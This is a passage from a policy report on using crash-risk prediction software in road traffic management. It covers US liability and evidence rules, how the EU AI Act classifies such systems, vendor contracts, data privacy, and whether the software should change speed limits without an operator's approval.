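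By that logic, choosing not to buy a model, or setting its alarm threshold at 0.9, looks like policy. Ignoring an alarm that the agency's own written procedure requires operators to act on looks like a mistake in carrying out policy. An agency should therefore be careful about writing "operators shall" in its manual if it lacks the staff to comply. It should also record how it chose the threshold. A calculation of costs and prevented crashes, like the decision rule described earlier, would help show that it made a real policy choice.

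English law has been less favourable to drivers on this point. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords ruled that a council's duty to maintain a road did not include a duty to paint a warning on it.

#### The federal shield for safety data

An agency may fear that a log of alarms will be used as evidence against it. This matters most when the log shows repeated alarms at the same ramp for years, because that suggests a fault in the road that the agency could have fixed.

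The U.S. Code's *Discovery and admission as evidence of certain reports and surveys* (2023) gives agencies some protection in lawsuits over crashes. It covers reports, lists and data that an agency compiles to identify or plan safety improvements at hazardous places under certain federal programmes, or to develop safety construction projects that could use federal highway money. In a lawsuit over a crash at one of those places, the other side can't obtain this material or use it as evidence. Lawyers know the rule as section 409 of Title 23, but Congress renumbered it 407 in 2021.

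The leading case is *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a collision at a junction in Washington State in July 1996, three weeks before the county won approval for federal money to improve it. The county refused Guillen's request for crash records. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule but read it narrowly. The public works department could withhold records it had collected for its funding application, but the sheriff could not withhold crash reports he had written for police purposes.

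Whether the shield covers a risk score therefore depends on why the agency made it. It probably covers a yearly ranking of sites made for a federal safety programme. A live score that operators use to decide where to lower the speed limit is made for running the road, so it is probably not covered, at least when the plaintiff requests it from the control room. Copying the live scores into a planning file would protect the file but not necessarily the originals. Courts would have to settle these questions.

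This legal protection may deprive an injured driver of the best evidence that the agency knew a junction was dangerous. Its defenders argue that without it, agencies would avoid recording which of their roads are dangerous. The text does not stop an agency from publishing its alarms and crash counts, so it does not justify keeping an evaluation secret.

### The European AI Act

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Software that sets speed limits on its own almost certainly qualifies. A crash-risk score that only advises an operator probably does not, though this depends on how the control room uses it.

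The best guide so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not law, but national regulators will use them as a starting point, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

In its draft examples, the European Commission treats software that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as a safety component. It does not treat a platform as a safety component if the platform only analyses traffic data and does not directly trigger any change that could affect safety. The example closest to a crash-risk score is software that predicts a power outage and warns the grid's control centre, where an operator can switch loads to prevent it. The Commission does not consider this software high-risk,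 because the warning is one precaution among several, the software takes no action itself, and a false warning causes no outage.

Ohio's prototype fits that description fairly well, except that a false outage warning stays inside the control centre, while a false crash warning may appear on a sign. The Texas study suggests that a message can itself cause crashes.

By contrast, another draft example counts software that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, even though it only detects them, because a missed object could lead to the bridge collapsing with people on it. A control room that cut its night patrols whenever the score was low would be relying on its software in a similar way, since a missed danger might then go unnoticed. An agency could therefore move its system towards the high-risk category by changing its staffing, even if the software stayed the same.

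ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, reports that its traffic-management group wrote to the EU's AI Office asking it to distinguish advisory tools from autonomous systems. In an earlier paper, ERTICO (2023) argued that the risk depends on what the software can trigger. Its example is a system that advises on speed limits and discards any advice outside a fixed range, such as 20 to 50 km/h. This resembles Tennessee's fixed rules. It prevents absurd limits, but it doesn't help if the software leaves the limit at 50 km/h when it should be 30.

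#### What the high-risk duties require

The duties fall partly on the provider, which develops the system, and partly on the deployer, here the road agency using it. An agency that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it can take on the provider's duties as well.

A high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life, and its provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A road agency should keep its logs for several years, because a trial of the kind described in the previous section may need a year or more of alarms.

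The system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override or ignore its output, and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, follow the provider's instructions, and make sure the input data they control suit the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and, if they think it has become dangerous, stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator.

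The Act exempts high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, including road traffic, from two of its usual requirements. Public bodies do not have to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people have no right under the Act to an explanation of an individual decision. A driver fined under an automatic speed limit would have to look to ordinary traffic law for the reason.

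These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new start date for this category is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Most of a five-year contract signed now will fall under the new rules, so the contract should specify who keeps the logs and who reports faults.

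### American rules

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and keep people in charge. Its examples of high-impact uses include traffic control systems. But it binds only federal agencies, and states and cities run nearly all American highways.

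States have also issued guidance. Ohio's, from December 2023, covers topics such as security, privacy and procurement for all kinds of state offices. Older traffic engineering rules are more demanding for a road agency. The federal manual on signs limits the drop in posted speed from one sign to the next to 10 mph, and state law determines where and for what reasons a speed limit may vary. These rules apply whether a person or an algorithm sets the limit.

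Congress has one bill directly on the subject. Representative Tracey Mann introduced the Roadway Safety Modernization Act, H.R. 6874, on 18 December 2025. According to a summary on Congress.wiki, it would let states spend federal highway-safety and freight money on predictive analytics and would have the US Department of Transportation issue guidance on privacy and validation. As of May 2026, the bill had not advanced since its introduction.

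According to the summary, better targeting will probably mean fewer crashes. This is possible, but the bill mainly concerns choosing which roads to invest in, a form of long-run ranking, and would not set out when a state should act on a live score. The guidance on validation could matter more than the money if it required vendors to report recall together with the share of road and time flagged. The bill could also strengthen an agency's claim that the evidence shield covers its predictions, since the shield protects data compiled under the same highway-safety programme.

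### Buying a model

Florida tested WayCare's model on its own roads before deciding whether to recommend it, and found that the share of crashes it caught was less than half what the company had reported. That test was a better basis for the decision than the 17% fall in crashes that the partners announced in Las Vegas.

Official approval is another option, but Britain's experience with it is mixed. Manufacturers told a government inquiry that type approval for enforcement devices could take three to five years and that its decisions were hard to understand, according to Highways Magazine. That is too slow for a model that retrains every day. The English cameras had type approval, but after an upgrade they still developed a fault in how they interacted with the signs. A useful test has to cover the whole chain from sensor to sign and be repeated after each significant update. Tennessee runs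 each new version for a month without letting it control any signs, which is a cheaper approach to copy.

National Highways got one thing right in its contract when it bought the camera system on the condition that the type approval remained valid. When the Home Office revoked the approval, the company could start ending its arrangement with the supplier, Verra Mobility. A road agency buying predictions could set a similar condition. It might require the model to catch at least a fifth more crashes than a timetable that flags the same number of windows. The agency would check this every six months on new data and have the right to leave if the model failed twice. WayCare's model would have passed this test on I-95 in the afternoon, where it caught about a third more crash windows than random flagging would have.

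#### Scores and logs

The agency needs every score, including those below the alarm threshold. Without them it can't work out the share of windows flagged, try a different threshold, or run a trial with some alarms hidden. Evaluators in Florida and Tennessee found that vendors and contractors don't provide this access by default. The contract should give the agency its own copy of the scores in a format that other software can read, and let it pass them to outside evaluators.

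Those rights also have to remain in force if the company is sold. Rekor, Missouri's supplier, bought WayCare in 2021. An agency whose records are stored on a vendor's server may have to negotiate with a new owner halfway through an evaluation.

#### Connected-vehicle data

Hard-braking and speed data come from people's cars, and many drivers don't know it. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling precise location and driving data without drivers' informed consent. Some of the data went to companies that supply reports to insurers.

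A crash-risk model can work without identifying drivers. It needs only the number of hard-braking events on each third of a mile every quarter-hour, so the agency can require the supplier to total the events before sending the data. On a quiet road at night, though, a count of one may still describe a single identifiable car. The usual remedy is to suppress small counts, such as those below five. This would remove most of the data from rural roads, which also have the fewest cameras, so the agency has to choose between privacy and coverage there. If the data don't improve the model's predictions on those roads, the agency has no reason to collect them.

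The agency should also forbid the supplier to reuse or sell the data it collects for the project, and delete the raw records once it has the totals. Otherwise a programme that drivers accept as a safety measure could raise their insurance premiums.

#### Vendors who help write the rules

Companies that build traffic software understand its failures better than most officials do, and regulators should hear from them. But their interests affect what they ask for. ERTICO's group wants a distinction between advisory and autonomous tools, which would determine which of its members' products carry the high-risk duties. The distinction may well be right, and a regulator can ask for examples of harm caused by advisory tools before adopting it.

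The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a vendor or consultant helps an agency define success. Almost any model would meet Ohio's project target, which was that crashes had occurred on days when a route had a high score. In Missouri, WSP both supported the pilot and evaluated it. An agency can take advice from such companies but write the success measures itself, publish them before the pilot starts, and pay someone else to measure the results.

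### Should the software act by itself?

The best argument for automatic action is that it is faster. Under FDOT's plan for Orlando, an operator had to verify the conditions and get a supervisor's approval before posting a new speed limit, and needed approval again to restore the old one. If posting the limit takes three minutes and the queue is growing at 10 mph, the tail of the queue moves half a mile in that time. At Etna, software reading a speed sensor would not have depended on anybody deciding to phone.

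Automatic rules also respond the same way to the same conditions and can record the reason for every change, which helps when a driver disputes a fine. Some systems, like Tennessee's, make too many decisions for people to approve each one.

Software repeats its mistakes until somebody notices. An officer with a faulty radar gun would have issued a few bad tickets, but the English fault caused wrong activations across 22 police forces for at least four years. FDOT relied on operators to disregard bad recommendations, which works for a queue they can see on a camera. It works much less well for a risk score, because a road that is about to have a crash usually looks like any other.

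Regulation can also encourage token human control. If a system avoids the European high-risk duties because an operator gives final approval, some agencies will be tempted to have operators approve every recommendation without reviewing it. This adds delay and very little safety. A better test of human control is how often operators reject recommendations and whether they are right to.

An agency can automate a lower speed limit without automating its enforcement. Software could post the lower limit at once, while cameras keep enforcing the old one until an operator confirms a legal ground for the change, such as heavy rain or a queue. If the operator finds none within a few minutes, the limit would go back up in steps and nobody would be fined for exceeding the lower one. Drivers who respond to the sign would still slow down during those minutes. Some drivers who ignore it would escape fines,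 but this would make little difference in the United States, where few variable limits have cameras.
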